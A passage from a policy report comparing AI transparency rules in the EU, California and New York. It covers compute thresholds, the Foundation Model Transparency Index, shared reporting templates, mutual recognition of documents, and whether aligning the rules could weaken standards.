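B's developer would have to produce fifteen kinds of document across the three jurisdictions instead of eight. The work would increase less than the number of documents, because the developer could use almost the same text in both states and adapt some of it from the EU documents. But the contents of the EU's documents would not change, and the states would still not require a copyright policy or a Model Report. The developer would have more requirements to reconcile than when the states didn't regulate B.

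The public would be able to read more about B, though. At present the developer sends B's safety framework and Model Report to the AI Office and might never publish even a summary. With the lower threshold, it would have to publish a framework and summaries of its risk assessments for Californians and New Yorkers, which anyone else could also read online.

Comparing B with C would still be difficult under a common compute threshold. C took 7.5 times as much compute to train as B, but its developer would not have to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments, because the developer's revenue is below $500 million. Readers would therefore have more information about B than about C, the larger model. To avoid this, the states would also have to change their revenue test.

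### What developers disclose in practice

Even identical requirements would not guarantee similar documents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how many of 100 kinds of information they made public. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The researchers finished scoring before October 2025, so the results predate California's law and came only about two months after the EU's duties began. Most EU documentation is also confidential, and providers had until 2027 to document older models. A low score is therefore not evidence that a company broke the law. The index shows how much discretion companies have when the law leaves public disclosure largely to them. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mainly reflect how highly each company prioritizes transparency.

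Signing the same code did not make companies equally open. Signatories to the EU's Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The Code may not have caused this difference, since more open companies may have been more willing to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, but Anthropic disclosed enough on almost every point where OpenAI did, and on others too. Meta refused to sign but scored in the same middle group as both.

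Companies were least open about their training data, their compute, and the use and effects of their models. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. A model may do well on a test only because it saw the answers in training, so a company could publish the scores a law requires and still leave readers unable to judge them.

There are similar gaps in what companies publish after release. A 2026 Partnership on AI study of 13 developers, most of them also in the index, found that a few leading organisations were working out what to share while the rest were slow to follow (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). The public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

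### Shared templates

A more direct way to make documents alike is to agree on the questions they answer. Bommasani and colleagues propose a standard transparency report based on their 100 items, in which developers also explain how they measured each figure. A company that withheld an answer would keep the heading so that readers would notice the gap, and would explain the omission where possible.

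A template for reporting benchmark scores has to include the test method. Google once compared its Gemini model with GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. It gave Gemini 32 worked examples and had it reason step by step, while GPT-4's score came from a simpler method with five examples. If a template recorded only the two MMLU scores, comparing them would be misleading.

The best evidence that templates work comes from an earlier edition of the transparency index. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports covering the same 100 items, and the average rose to 58. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 items. The 2025 average was lower, but the researchers had changed many of the questions and had to gather information themselves for six companies.

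Standard questions can also reveal things a company might prefer not to disclose. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to report how many content moderators they have for each language. X reported more than 2,000 for English but no more than two for several other languages, including Polish and Dutch.

A template could save developers work even if thresholds stay different. Suppose three regulators each ask 20 questions, and 12 of those questions are about the same subjects. If the regulators word them differently, a developer must write 60 answers. With the same wording for the 12, it writes 36:

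12 + (3 × 8) = 36

A common threshold without a common template would leave the developer with 60.

Howell and Ifayemi also want standard documents and would prioritize the description of training data, which the experts they consulted considered especially useful. But they found no consensus on what good documentation contains, and membership fees and the time required can make it hard for small civil society groups to take part in standards bodies. The EU's Model Documentation Form might be the easiest place to start. Other governments could adopt its fields without adopting the EU's thresholds, although they would have to add a field for test results.

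### Accepting another government's documents

Governments could also keep their own requirements but accept documents prepared for another government. California and New York already allow this for incident reports filed under approved federal rules. In New York, a developer that chooses this option must send the state a copy of the federal report when filing it.

Extending this to the EU would be harder. California could let a company submit its EU Model Report in place of a summary of its risk assessments, but the Model Report is confidential and California's document is for the public, so the company would have to publish a redacted version. Howell and Ifayemi suggest that AI safety institutes might later recognise each other's evaluations, which would avoid some repeated testing if each institute trusts the others' methods.

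Common coverage would help the EU and California accept each other's documents. The EU could not accept a Californian safety framework for Model B, because California does not currently require one. If both governments covered Model B, each would at least have a document for the other to consider.

A single document for several regulators would save the most work. Howell and Ifayemi suggested that the G7 could develop the Hiroshima code until it was detailed enough to serve as a code of practice under the EU AI Act. The EU published its own code instead, and the questions in the Hiroshima framework are still mostly about a company's general practices. A more modest version would have a shared core on testing, risks and safeguards, with separate annexes for matters such as copyright in the EU and ownership in New York. California's law would allow this, since a longer system card can count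 as a transparency report.

### Would alignment lower standards?

Howell and Ifayemi warn that governments might agree on the "lowest common denominator". New York's amendment suggests that this can happen. When the state adopted California's approach, it dropped its independent audit requirement, its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its special protections for employees who report safety concerns. It also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

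New York also gained some requirements, including the transparency report and regular summaries of risks from internal use. It lowered the threshold for the most serious harms from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50. But overall, it gave up its strictest rules. It is hard to know how much of this was due to alignment with California's law, because the audit requirement had already faced fierce opposition. Negotiators may simply have found California's law a convenient text to settle on.

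Agreeing on a threshold could lower standards. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 to match California's and New York's, Model B would leave the EU's upper tier, and its developer would no longer have to notify the Commission or write a safety framework and Model Report. The three jurisdictions would agree on which models needed extra documentation, but regulators would know less about Model B.

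A national law could have either effect in the United States. A House draft would override state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A later Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

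Campaigners disagree about whether California's rules would be good enough for the whole country. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Both could be right, since a law that starts with transparency can also require someone to check the documents.

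Howell and Ifayemi advise governments to start early, before incompatible rules become entrenched, but to pursue interoperability only once they have a good baseline of practice. This is hard to follow, but governments could do both by agreeing early on how developers should describe tests and measure compute, while leaving each country free to require more information or outside checks. Illinois has done something similar by adding third-party evaluation to a law modelled on California's and New York's. Developers there will have an extra duty but can still reuse much of what they write for the other two states.
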